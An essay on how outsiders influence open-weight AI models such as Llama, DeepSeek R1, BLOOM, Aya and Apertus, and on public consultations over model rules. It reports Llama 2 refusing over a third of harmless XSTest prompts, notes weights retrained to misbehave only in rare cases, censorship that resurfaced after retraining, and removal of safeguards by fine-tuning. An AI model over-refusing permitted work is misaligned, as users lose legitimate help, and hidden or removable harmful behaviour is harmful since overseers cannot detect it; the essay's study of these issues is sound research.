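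Almost every important feature that began outside the owning company came from an organisation that could spare engineers. The owner usually had no reason to object, because the feature made its product safer or more attractive. State encryption may have been an exception, if it conflicted with HashiCorp's paid product.

Money and skill were less useful for reversing a decision. Owners gave way when another organisation had something they wanted or could manage without them. Mozilla could manage without the owner over JPEG XL, and so could Redis's contributors once they had Valkey. Transparency, in West and O'Mahony's sense, helped critics make their case but gave them no power over the decision.

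Kubernetes, which Google needed its rivals to adopt, was the only case where outsiders got a binding vote over the whole project. At Redis, the company's one remaining form of control, its power over the licence, was enough to drive outside contributors away.

These patterns come from six projects that became well known, often because people fought over them, so they can't prove what causes outside influence. Companies that listened early and avoided a dispute are mostly missing, and so are small projects that outsiders quietly gave up on. The conditions also occur together, and with at least as many possible explanations as projects, nobody can isolate the effect of one. For example, Google might have listened to its partners in Kubernetes even without a foundation. A better test would compare many projects before and after a handover with similar ones whose owners kept control, and would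 count decisions as well as code. Yue and Nagle's study comes closest, but it covers one handover and measures contributions rather than decisions.

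## Llama and other company-released models: where outsiders can enter

Outsiders can patch some of the software that AI companies use to train their models, such as PyTorch, but they have much less access to the models themselves. Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models since. Each company chose the training data, decided what its model should refuse and set the release date. Outsiders mostly contribute by supplying data, testing models, or altering them after release.

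### From training data to release

A company building a model starts with text, much of it from public collections. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with developers of 14 open model projects, including one at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). BAAI took its training text mainly from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and the Pile, a cleaned collection that the research group EleutherAI assembled. The people who wrote those pages had no say in what BAAI built from them.

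Meta discloses less about its data. Meta (2024) reported that Llama 3's training data was seven times as large as Llama 2's, and that it had left out some sources it knew contained a lot of personal information. Meta did not publish the data, so outsiders can't check those choices.

Some outsiders supply data on purpose. AI Singapore, a research programme at the National University of Singapore, worked with Google Research to collect and transcribe speech in Southeast Asian languages. Vercel, which resells access to AI models, says on its product page *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* that customers pay much less for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 if they let Meta train on what they send and receive. The offer gives these "contributors" no say in what the next model learns from their data.

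Outsiders find it harder to contribute to pre-training because it takes large numbers of specialised chips, and some companies treat their methods as trade secrets. They can still work on the shared software it uses. For example, developers at Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, found and reported a bug in how PyTorch shuffled numbers. But few people have the skills to help even with this software. EleutherAI publishes its training software, but one of its developers told Linåker and colleagues that outside contributions were rare.

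Post-training is the stage that matters most for a model's values and safety behaviour. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward it for giving the kinds of answers that human graders prefer. The graders influence how the model behaves, but they usually don't set the rules they grade by. For example, the people who graded answers for Meta AI, an assistant built on Llama 3, sorted them according to Meta's guidelines.

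Linåker and colleagues found relatively little outside collaboration in post-training. One exception was Hugging Face, which sent an unfinished version of its small model SmolLM to several startups and used their feedback before the release. Companies also share some of their post-training data. BAAI published one such dataset, Infinity Instruct, and within three months outside developers had used it on more than 130 models.

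Companies invite outsiders to help with safety tests more often. Before releasing Llama 3, Meta had outside experts try to provoke it into harmful answers, a practice called red teaming. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous they could become if a skilled team retrained them to do harm. It asked outside experts to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. The reviewers improved the test, but OpenAI decided what result would be good enough.

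The owner also decides whether to release a model. Meta promised in 2024 to run safety tests before deciding whether to publish its largest Llama 3 model. In October 2026 it published the weights of a much larger model after judging that the model met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model.

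### Why a model can't take a patch

A reviewer can read a volunteer's fix to Go's sine function and see what it does. A model's refusal to explain how to stop a computer program comes from billions of weights acting together, which also help the model write poems and solve equations. Researchers can sometimes find parts of a model that affect a particular behaviour, but they can't read a changed set of weights and tell which other behaviours have changed.

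The usual way to correct the behaviour is more training. Developers need new examples, a way to score the answers and enough computing power. They also need to test the model again, because learning to answer questions about stopping programs might make it more willing to answer dangerous ones. The company has all of this but usually keeps the examples and scoring private, so an outsider can't repeat the original post-training with one thing changed.

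The company would also take a risk by accepting weights that an outsider had retrained. A reviewer might spot malicious code in a patch to Go, but would see nothing unusual in the weights of a model that someone had trained to misbehave only in rare circumstances.

Developers can combine weights only in a limited way, by blending models that descend from the same original. Hobbyists often do this, and OrangeMix, a popular anime image generator, was made this way. But they can judge a blend only by trying it, and blending doesn't help with a company's next model if that model has a different size or design.

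Companies also have little reason to keep improving an old model. Go's developers fix the same program for years, but a company with limited computing power usually gains more from training a new model than from updating a released one. This limits outsiders' useful contributions to complaints, test questions and data, which have an effect only if the company chooses to use them in the next round of training.

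### Requests from users, decisions by companies

Linåker and colleagues began their selection of projects with the 250 most downloaded text models on Hugging Face that developers had derived from widely adapted originals. They found no community-run projects in that set, so they added some they already knew. They interviewed 17 developers, usually for 30 to 60 minutes, at companies, research institutes, non-profits and volunteer groups in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. One researcher coded each interview, and a second checked the coding.

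Researchers found that the company-led projects, including Llama and SmolLM, involved very few outsiders before release. Users could send requests through the companies' channels, but the companies chose whether to respond, and staff and contractors kept the final say over design. AI Singapore, which adapts other organisations' models to Southeast Asian languages, did have direct contact with the teams behind Llama and Google's Gemma. As with Android, an organisation with something to offer got closer to the company than ordinary users did.

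The study relies on what developers said about their own projects, and only one interviewee came from Meta. But the researchers sought out projects that collaborated with others, so a random sample of company-released models would probably have been even more closed.

In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) measured what outsiders do after release, using the public records of 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 94,997, or 8.5%, had any discussion comment or pull request. Activity around a model lasted 43 days on average, and the average model attracted about two participants. Interest peaked early and fell sharply over roughly the first 50 days.

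Most of the million silent models were probably never meant to have a community, because anyone can upload an experiment in a few minutes. The 8.5% therefore understates the interest in well-known models. The data also leave out discussions on GitHub, Reddit and the chat service Discord. But communities with more than 100 contributors usually declined more steeply than smaller ones, whereas popular software projects tend to last longer than less popular ones.

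Pull requests from outsiders often concerned documentation and seldom the model itself. The most common exchanges were requests for help, documentation or access, so Choksi and colleagues call the groups around these models user communities rather than developer communities. One exception was Geneformer, a model for research on gene activity, to which outsiders sent substantial technical changes. A research consortium runs it, and its training process is open, unlike Llama's. Choksi and colleagues distinguish a model's "use openness", the freedom to run and alter it, from its "process openness", the ability to see and repeat how its developers made it. Llama 3 had neither in full, because Meta restricted its use and withheld the training data. By this measure Llama is less transparent than Chromium.

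### Llama 2's refusals

Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, often refused harmless requests. A month later, researchers led by Paul Röttger published XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, and Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. Developers complained to Meta. When Llama 3 came out in April 2024, Meta acknowledged their feedback and said the model should answer "How do I kill a computer program?" but refuse to help someone kill a neighbour. Meta had trained Llama 3 on examples that taught this distinction, and reported that the new model was significantly less likely to refuse by mistake.

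Other tests suggest that the change was real. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined what happens when a user asks a model to take on the identity of someone from a particular social group and then do a task, such as judging whether a text is offensive. Later Llama models mistakenly refused substantially less often than earlier ones, and the small Llama 3.2 model never refused. Newer versions of Alibaba's Qwen also improved, but Google's Gemma got worse, and one Gemma 2 model refused 13% of the offensiveness tasks. Newer models don't always refuse less, which makes it more likely that Meta's changes to its training mattered.

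The case is good evidence that outside complaints can affect a model's safety behaviour, because Meta named the complaint, the remedy and the result. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can get a company to do something it doesn't want to do. Meta was building its own assistant on Llama 3, so it had its own reason to fix a model that wouldn't discuss computer programs, and it might have found the fault without help. Developers also wanted fewer refusals, and Llama's history has no equally clear case of outsiders persuading Meta to make a model refuse more.

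People also complained about Meta's licence. Before downloading Llama 3 from Hugging Face, they had to accept Meta's terms and provide personal details, and Meta could reject their requests. A thread about rejected requests drew 53 responses, some pointing to copies that other users had uploaded. A developer at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, told Linåker and colleagues that he could not get a licence because he was in mainland China.

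The terms changed over time, as the table shows.

| Release | Date | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; nobody may use its answers to improve other language models |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | As for Llama 2, and the name of a derivative must begin with "Llama 3" |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Developers may use its answers to improve other models, whose names must begin with "Llama" |
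| Muse Spark | April 2026 | No weights |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Apache License 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Muse Model License, free for many developers, with some commercial terms |

The Llama 3.1 change helped developers who train small models on the answers of large ones. It also helped Meta, because the naming rule meant that the names of the resulting models advertised Llama. Meta kept the 700-million-user limit, which mainly affects its largest competitors, in Llama 3.2.

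### Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and gpt-oss

Other companies have also changed their models after complaints. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, could either answer immediately or reason at length first. That July, the Qwen team announced that, after talking with the community, it would train separate models for each mode. In September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus to fix faults that users had reported in V3.1, such as answers that mixed Chinese and English.

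Google had published its Gemma models under its own terms, which included a list of prohibited uses. In response to complaints about licensing, it released Gemma 4 under the Apache licence in April 2026 and credited feedback from developers.

OpenAI asked for opinions earlier in the process. In spring 2025, months before it released gpt-oss, it held feedback events for developers and invited them to fill in a form about what they wanted from an open-weight model. It never published a list of the suggestions it adopted, so outsiders can't tell how much their feedback changed. That October it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies messages as acceptable or unacceptable according to rules written by the developers using it. Outsiders can therefore choose the safety rules, but only in their own products.

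In all these cases, users wanted changes that made the model more useful or easier to adopt, and the companies gained by agreeing. Successful requests are also easier to find than failed ones, because companies announce the feedback they act on and rarely list what they ignored.

### What Meta does now

For a few months in 2026, Meta seemed to be giving up on open weights. In April it released Muse Spark without the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, although chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised open models later. In August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. The developer Simon Willison welcomed its Apache licence as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old" (*Introducing Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models,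 Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had also promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta released them in October as Muse Spark Open.

In an essay published with the August release, Zuckerberg warned against a future in which a few people, companies or governments control the most advanced AI, and argued for distributing it broadly (Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). By this he meant giving people access to the models. Osborne distinguishes between sharing the use of AI and sharing the decisions about it, and Meta's releases share only the use. The developers who depended on Meta's weights had no vote when it closed its leading model in April or when it opened a version in October.

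Meta therefore now releases some models openly, under varying terms, when they meet its own safety thresholds. Outsiders can do a lot with these models. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for training Muse Spark Open further, with examples or with rewards. But the model has 816 billion weights, and just running it on desktop computers takes two of Apple's most powerful machines, so few volunteers can afford to train it further.

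### R1 1776, a fork of DeepSeek's model

People who can't change a company's model can change their own copy, as OpenTofu's developers did with Terraform. The best-known example involving a model's values is R1 1776, which the American AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had published the weights of its R1 model a month earlier under a licence that allows almost any use. R1 reasoned well, but when asked about subjects the Chinese government censors, it avoided the question or gave the official line. In Perplexity's example, a user asked how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of the chip maker Nvidia, and R1 replied with the government's position on Taiwan.

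Perplexity had experts list about 300 censored topics, then collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages from consenting users. It gathered factual answers, with the reasoning behind them, and trained R1 on them. It then tested the model on more than 1,000 questions about sensitive subjects, with people and other AI models judging whether the answers were evasive. Perplexity reported that the retrained model, R1 1776, answered the questions without censorship and did about as well as the original R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

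Perplexity chose the topics for both the training and the test, so the test is less informative about other topics. The researchers Can Rager and David Bau later examined a smaller version with 70 billion weights. The full-precision copy largely avoided the old refusals, but a compressed copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits to fit on cheaper machines, again refused in line with the Chinese government's position. The retraining had apparently hidden some of the old behaviour without removing it.

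DeepSeek did not adopt the change. In May 2025 it released an updated R1, and a developer who compares how models handle controversial speech found it the most restrictive DeepSeek model so far on criticism of the Chinese government. DeepSeek had a strong reason not to adopt the change, since Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Skill, money and a working result helped outsiders get features into Android and Kubernetes. Perplexity had all three, but its change conflicted with what DeepSeek's government required.

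Changes to derivative models seldom make it back into the original, even when politics plays no part. DeepSeek could not have copied Perplexity's weights into its next model the way a software project can merge a fork's code. It would have had to obtain Perplexity's training examples and repeat the fine-tuning. The two main licences for these models, Apache and MIT, don't require anyone to share training examples. By the time someone has improved one model, its maker is often training the next. Choksi and colleagues argue that forks will probably never give outsiders as much leverage over models as over software, because users move on to the next model before a fork can build a community. Perplexity stopped offering R1 1776 to its developer customers in the summer of 2025, about half a year after releasing it.

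Developers can use outsiders' research findings more easily than weights outsiders have modified. Sander Land and Max Bartolo studied words and word fragments that were rare in training data and made models produce nonsense. A developer at Ai2 told Linåker and colleagues that Land and Bartolo's paper had started a line of work that improved Ai2's models. Ai2 publishes its training data, which made the cause of the nonsense easier to confirm.

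### Safeguards after release

The freedom that let Perplexity remove censorship also lets people remove protections against serious harm. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain an open-weight model to answer requests that its maker trained it to refuse, and many people publish such versions. Safeguards can also weaken accidentally when a developer trains a model on harmless material, so people who adapt a model should repeat the safety tests.

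Downstream developers can also make a model safer. A hospital or school that wants stricter rules can train the model further or put a separate filter in front of it. But these changes protect only the people who use that version, and anyone who wants a more dangerous one can still choose it. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted in February 2026 that people can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that developers can't recall weights after releasing them.

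Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive retraining. In late 2024 a group re-examined two published defences and found that both could fail after small changes to the test. TamperBench, a benchmark from early 2026, compares defences by putting 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering. It measures how much resistance a defence adds. Some defences held up better than others, but the benchmark does not show that any of them is permanent.

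The most promising approach works earlier, in pre-training. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere filtered the training data for a set of small models to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. These models withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with safeguards added later, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. Filtering also works only where safety depends on missing knowledge, so removing text about race or politics wouldn't prevent racist abuse or political bias.

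If filtering proves to be the most durable safeguard, outsiders will have a harder time influencing models, because developers would settle an important part of a model's safety behaviour when they choose the pre-training data. Companies rarely disclose that data, and outsiders can't easily change it later. The developers who filtered the small models published their work, so others could at least examine their choices.

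Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training because its weights are open. Meta reported strong safeguards across the risks it measured, but its announcement gives no results for the model after others retrain it. For an open-weight model, those results matter as much as its behaviour at release.

### The five kinds of influence

Companies accept outsiders' corrections to a model's documentation, but they don't merge outsiders' changes to its weights. The nearest equivalent to an accepted patch is a complaint that affects the next round of training, as happened with complaints about Llama 2's refusals.

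Outsiders have introduced features around the models. In March 2023, shortly after the first Llama came out, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that let people run the model on an ordinary laptop. Meta now lists llama.cpp among the programs that support Muse Spark Open and advertises running that model at home. Gerganov's work let more people use Llama but gave him no influence over the model's answers.

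Qwen abandoned its two-in-one design and Google changed Gemma's licence, but neither reversal concerned the model's values. None of the companies discussed here has given outsiders a binding vote on a model.

Derivative models are the equivalent of forks. The Meta developer whom Linåker and colleagues interviewed counted about 60,000 altered versions of Llama that people had uploaded again. Few have the maintainers, regular releases and users that a viable fork needs. Typhoon, a Thai model from the innovation arm of the bank SCB, does have a series of releases. Like LineageOS, it depends on companies for the expensive work and starts again from a new base when a better one comes out. But it can switch suppliers, which LineageOS cannot, and its versions have built on models from Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and Google. Its developers can avoid a company whose choices they dislike, although they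 still have to accept much of what the next company put into its pre-training.

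## BLOOM, Aya and Apertus: models with outside contributors from the start

Unlike Typhoon, a few projects have brought outsiders in before pre-training. The largest was BigScience, a research workshop that built BLOOM. The model has 176 billion weights, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Over 1,000 volunteers took part in the workshop between May 2021 and July 2022, according to *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023).

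BLOOM's main goal was set before the volunteers arrived. In late 2020 and early 2021 Thomas Wolf, the chief scientist of Hugging Face, talked with the French public bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer about what its nearly 2,700 specialised chips could do. They soon settled on a very large multilingual language model, as Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) recount in *BigScience*, and a public grant paid for the computing time. Hugging Face then sent out 200 to 300 invitations and later opened the project to anyone. About 1,200 people registered, and the organisers could trace contributions to the published work from 365 of them. Participants could start new working groups, and the number of groups grew from the ten first proposed to 30.

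### What BigScience's volunteers decided

Volunteers had power over which languages BLOOM learned. The organisers began with eight of the most widely spoken languages and added related ones from Africa and India on the advice of language communities. After that, any three people fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide how engineers processed the text (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). BLOOM ended up with 46 human languages. None of the companies discussed so far has a rule like this.

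BLOOM's training data contained very little text in some of the languages it covered. It included 485 gigabytes of English but only 0.4 gigabytes for all the Niger-Congo languages of Africa combined. Given one example translation, BLOOM scored 45 out of 100 when translating English into French, but about 1 when translating between Swahili and Yoruba.

Volunteers also found 252 sources of text, many at hackathons. The organisers still took 38% of the data from a general web crawl, partly because a model of this size needed more text than people could pick by hand.

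The data groups' approach to filtering web text was plainly a choice about values. Developers often clean web text with lists of banned words, but Le Scao and colleagues cite a list that was meant to remove pornography and also removed LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English. BigScience's filters instead targeted spam and other text that people hadn't written for other people. The people who had picked the sources made the judgements about content, and fluent speakers set the filters' thresholds for each language.

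The volunteers' ethical charter took months of fortnightly discussions. It names five values: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, explain that the drafters drew on the Confucian idea of harmony so that people with conflicting values could work together without first agreeing on definitions. More people joined in once there was a draft, and the participants adopted the final version through a questionnaire. The questionnaire reached people who had no time for ethical debates, but it left less room to argue over individual points.

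The charter guided the people building BLOOM. It shaped the choice of data and the licence, but nobody trained the model to follow it.

### What Hugging Face kept

BigScience tried to decide by consensus, which meant talking until the group had dealt with every major objection. In a few cases, participants asked a core organiser to decide, according to Jernite and colleagues. All three organisers worked at Hugging Face.

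Linåker and colleagues describe more concentrated control. Between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked on the project full-time, only the company dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientist had the final say. The two accounts may differ because one describes everyday practice and the other who could overrule whom.

The supercomputer's schedule strengthened the company's position. The grant set a deadline for the data, so groups that should have worked one after another had to work at the same time. Ideally, for example, the volunteers would have agreed on rules for handling data before looking for sources. Akiki and colleagues write that when consensus was too slow for a deadline, the founding institutions, meaning Hugging Face, often solved the problem with their own resources. They doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help.

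A developer at EleutherAI was blunter, telling Linåker and colleagues that BigScience "was done by committee" and that committees are "very inefficient ways to reach consensus". The developer was comparing BigScience with EleutherAI's more centralised approach, in which a core team makes the final decisions on its own main software. Some volunteers partly agreed. In a survey after the project, most suggestions for next time were for a bit more steering, earlier entry or more funding. Only 24 people answered, but none ruled out joining a follow-up.

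### A licence that bars some uses

The volunteers first discussed banning commercial use. They found "commercial" hard to define and often less relevant to the risk of harm than other details of how someone used the model, according to Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in a later part of *Social Context of LLMs*. The final licence instead bars 13 kinds of use. The list drew on participants' opinions, the project's own description of BLOOM's limits and the EU's planned AI law. Anyone who publishes a derivative model has to pass the restrictions on. BLOOM doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source because of these restrictions.

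One clause of BLOOM's licence forbids publishing text generated by the model without saying that a machine wrote it. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a thread opened by the BigScience member yjernite, a researcher objected that this threatened work on hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people get around censorship. Such a message is useless if it carries a label. A member of BigScience promised to discuss the point with others, but the thread shows no change to the licence.

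It is also unclear who would enforce the terms. The licence, published by BigScience (2022), names the project's participants as the licensor, but BigScience never became a legal entity. The idea still spread to the image generator Stable Diffusion, which came out a month after BLOOM under a licence that grew out of the same work.

### How BLOOM behaved

BLOOM wasn't trained to refuse any requests. The project also released BLOOMZ, a version trained further on tasks such as translation and summarising, using a collection of prompts that volunteers had started at hackathons. This made BLOOMZ much better at following instructions, but the prompts weren't meant to teach it which requests to refuse.

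On HELM, a Stanford University benchmark, BLOOM was one of the best models for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average in English. In another test, BLOOM had to choose the more likely or realistic of two sentences, a stereotype and the same statement about a different group. It chose the stereotype about half the time in both English and French, as it would have by guessing. Le Scao and colleagues call this a preliminary study. Neither test can show whether the charter or the volunteers' choice of sources made a difference, because there is no version of BLOOM built without them.

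BLOOM's accuracy in English on HELM was close to that of the original GPT-3, but it trailed OpenAI's newer InstructGPT and Meta's OPT, a model of the same size released two months earlier. BLOOM did better than OPT at summarising text in several languages. In February 2023 Meta reported that a Llama model with 13 billion weights, less than a tenth of BLOOM's size, beat GPT-3 on most tests.

### Aya: volunteers write the examples

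Cohere for AI, the non-profit arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, gave volunteers a narrower job. They wrote questions and answers in their own languages and rated and corrected existing ones. According to *Aya Dataset* (2024), 2,997 people produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages over eight months.

The Aya model, released in February 2024, covered 101 languages, largely because the researchers also reformatted and translated existing datasets. The resulting collection had 513 million examples, about 2,500 for every one the volunteers had written or corrected.

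Cohere for AI's staff set the plan, structure and deadlines, while volunteers chose how much to do and some of them led the work in their language. Staff also chose to start from Google's mT5 because it covered about 100 languages. That choice limited what volunteers could add. They had written examples in Wolof, a West African language, but *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the researchers had to leave it out of training because mT5 didn't include it.

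Aya did better than BLOOMZ on most tasks and covered about twice as many languages. Aya was trained on a mixture of data, so this result doesn't show how much the volunteers' examples helped.

The source of Aya's safety behaviour is easier to trace. Cohere's researchers had another model write refusals to harmful requests, then trained Aya on them. The researchers' instructions determined what that model refused, and the volunteers had no part in writing them. Human experts judged that Aya's harmful answers to hostile prompts fell by 78% to 89% after this training.

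Later in 2024 Cohere for AI went further and had native speakers of eight languages write harmful prompts. The speakers also marked whether each harm was universal or specific to their culture, so they helped define harm.

Cohere's next model, Aya 23, covered 23 languages instead of 101 so that it could perform better in each. Cohere built it on its own base model and released it under a licence that barred commercial use. People who had volunteered for the dropped languages could still use the first Aya model and their data, which remained public, but they had no vote on these changes.

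### Apertus: a charter for the model itself

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published its weights, code and training data under the Apache licence. Unlike BigScience's charter, which was for people, the Swiss AI Charter is for the model. Its 11 articles cover topics such as answer quality, safety, conflicts between values, democracy, personal autonomy and openness about being an AI.

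The charter affects Apertus through its recommended instructions and its post-training. *Apertus* (2025), the project's technical report, recommends that anyone who runs the model as a chatbot give it standing instructions, which include a summary of the charter and a direction to align with Swiss constitutional values and democratic traditions. Anyone who downloads the model can delete these instructions, but the effects of post-training are harder to undo. For questions on which people disagree, another AI model scored possible answers against the charter, and the developers trained Apertus to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

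The project's researchers wrote the charter and then surveyed a small group of Swiss residents, who mostly agreed with its principles. This is weak evidence of public influence, because they were reacting to finished principles and few people object to accuracy or respect in general. People are more likely to disagree when two principles conflict, and the developers and the scoring model handled those cases. Some AI companies have also consulted the public on similar questions.

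The strongest power outsiders had over Apertus was to withhold their text from its training data. The developers excluded websites whose owners had opted out of crawling by AI companies, even if an archive had copied the pages before the owners objected.

### Marin's public experiments and Bielik's toxicity ratings

Marin, which researchers at Stanford launched in May 2025, comes closest to accepting patches to a model. An outsider who thinks a different mix of data would help can propose an experiment on GitHub and submit the code. Other people review the code in public, and all results are public, including failures. Reviewers can read a change to the training recipe, unlike a change to the weights.

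Each experiment still needs computing time, and the lab decides which ones get it. Most have concerned data, model design or training speed, where people can resolve disagreements by comparing test scores. Marin's method would be harder to apply to values, because no test score can determine what a model should refuse.

Volunteers on the Polish project Bielik have made judgements of that kind. They gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys about whether texts were toxic, according to Linåker and colleagues. SpeakLeash, the foundation behind Bielik, has since used volunteers' ratings to train Bielik Guard, a small separate model that flags hate, sexual content and other risky text in Polish. The ratings reflect what Polish speakers find offensive, but developers can choose whether to use the filter.

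SpeakLeash's founders make the important decisions about training Bielik, which started from a model by the French company Mistral. The foundation has about 100 active members on Discord and more than 3,500 passive ones, but one of its developers said the internal team does most of the training because few people in Poland have the skills.

| Project | What outsiders shaped | What the organisers kept | Outsiders' effect on values and safety |
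|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Languages, sources, licence | Goal, computing time, final word | Barred uses and some data choices, but no refusals |
| Aya | Examples in 65 languages | Base model, deadlines, refusals | Native speakers later helped define harms |
| Apertus | Website owners could withhold text | Almost everything, including the charter | Residents commented on finished principles |
| Marin | Training experiments | Computing time | Little so far |
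| Bielik | Polish data, tools, toxicity ratings | Training of the main model | Ratings used in a separate filter |

### Capability, use and status in 2026

None of these models was the best available when it came out. Apertus trailed the strongest open-weight company models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3. Marin's first model, with 8 billion weights, beat a Llama model of the same size on 14 of 19 tests, but that Llama model was ten months old. The projects were more competitive in languages that companies had neglected.

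The gap in use is probably even wider. A Meta developer told Linåker and colleagues that people had downloaded Llama models and their derivatives 650 million times, and none of these projects is likely to have come close to that number.

BigScience ended in 2022. BLOOM is still available, but newer models have long surpassed it. What the project's participants learned had a more lasting influence. Some took code and techniques to Mistral and Cohere, and Hugging Face used the experience to improve its own software. Other participants continued in BigCode, a follow-up project that built models for programming and let developers remove their code from the training data.

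The other four projects have carried on after releasing their first models. Cohere released Tiny Aya, a set of small models for about 70 languages, in February 2026. Work on Apertus, Marin and Bielik also continued into 2026.

### The five kinds of influence

The nearest thing to an accepted patch in these projects is a dataset, a source or, at Marin, an experiment.

The languages that small groups added to BLOOM are the best example of a feature begun by outsiders. Because Hugging Face and the French state supplied the engineering and computing time, these groups didn't need engineers to spare, unlike the organisations behind SELinux in Android and access control in Kubernetes.

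There is no clear case of outsiders reversing an organiser's decision. BigScience participants dropped the idea of a non-commercial licence, but they did so before anything was final.

BigScience's language rule worked much like a binding right, since three people could use it without winning a vote. The questionnaire on the charter was the closest BigScience came to holding a vote. But unlike Kubernetes' contributors, BigScience's contributors never elected the people in charge, and Hugging Face could overrule them.

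Apertus and Marin should be the easiest models to fork, because their developers publish the data and code as well as the weights. An outsider who disliked an early choice could change it and train the model again, but that would be expensive. A single training run for BLOOM took three and a half months on 384 specialised chips, which the volunteers could use only because a government had paid for them.

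## Public consultations on how models should behave

The developers of Apertus wrote a charter for their model and then asked Swiss residents what they thought of it. Larger AI companies have consulted more people, and sometimes let them propose rules. Most of these consultations concerned closed models, whose weights outsiders can't download, such as Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. They are still relevant to open-weight models because companies shape both kinds in post-training, often with similar written rules. Companies should find it easier to act on public input with closed models, which they can revise at any time, than with weights people have already downloaded.

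Anthropic calls its rules for model behavior a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. In 2022, Anthropic introduced a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model writes two answers to a prompt and a second model picks the one that better fits a rule, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The developers train a scoring model on many of these choices, then reward the first model for answers that score well. Outsiders can read a rule like this and suggest a better one, even though they can't usefully edit a model's weights.

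The Model Spec contains defaults, which people using the model may override, and hard rules, which they may not. A model should refuse to help build a bomb whatever the user says, but it can insult a user who asks for a comic "roast", despite a default against abuse. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company trains its models to follow the document and tests whether they do, though they don't yet follow it fully. The public can comment on the document and any employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text.

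### A thousand Americans propose rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways of giving the public a say in technology, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's method was appealing because it gave the organisers a direct way to turn written principles into a model's behaviour.

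*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a public consultation for which a survey company recruited 1,002 people who matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Only people who had recently read about generative AI or discussed it could take part, because participants in a trial run without this filter had sent in confused and irrelevant suggestions. Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

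The Collective Intelligence Project's moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults, and anything they judged irrelevant or technically impossible. They removed the proposal that the AI should report illegal activity. A chatbot in 2023 had no means of reporting anything, but AI agents can now send emails, so that exclusion would be harder to defend today.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated how likely a random member of each group was to agree, and multiplied the two probabilities:

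consensus score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A statement scores about 0.90 if 95% of each group supports it, but only 0.38 if 95% of one group and 40% of the other do, even if the first group is so large that most participants agree. The formula therefore stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes the questions that divide people. Participants proposed both that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither proposal passed, so the public's constitution gives a model no guidance when the two conflict.

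The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They matched the number because they worried that training might fail on a document much longer or shorter than one that had already worked. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the length of Anthropic's document determined how many of the public's ideas they kept. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers.

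### What changed in the model

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on balanced and objective answers, and on making the AI accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's staff more often listed things to avoid.

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, so any difference in their results should come from those rules. The models did about equally well on tests of ability, as the table shows.

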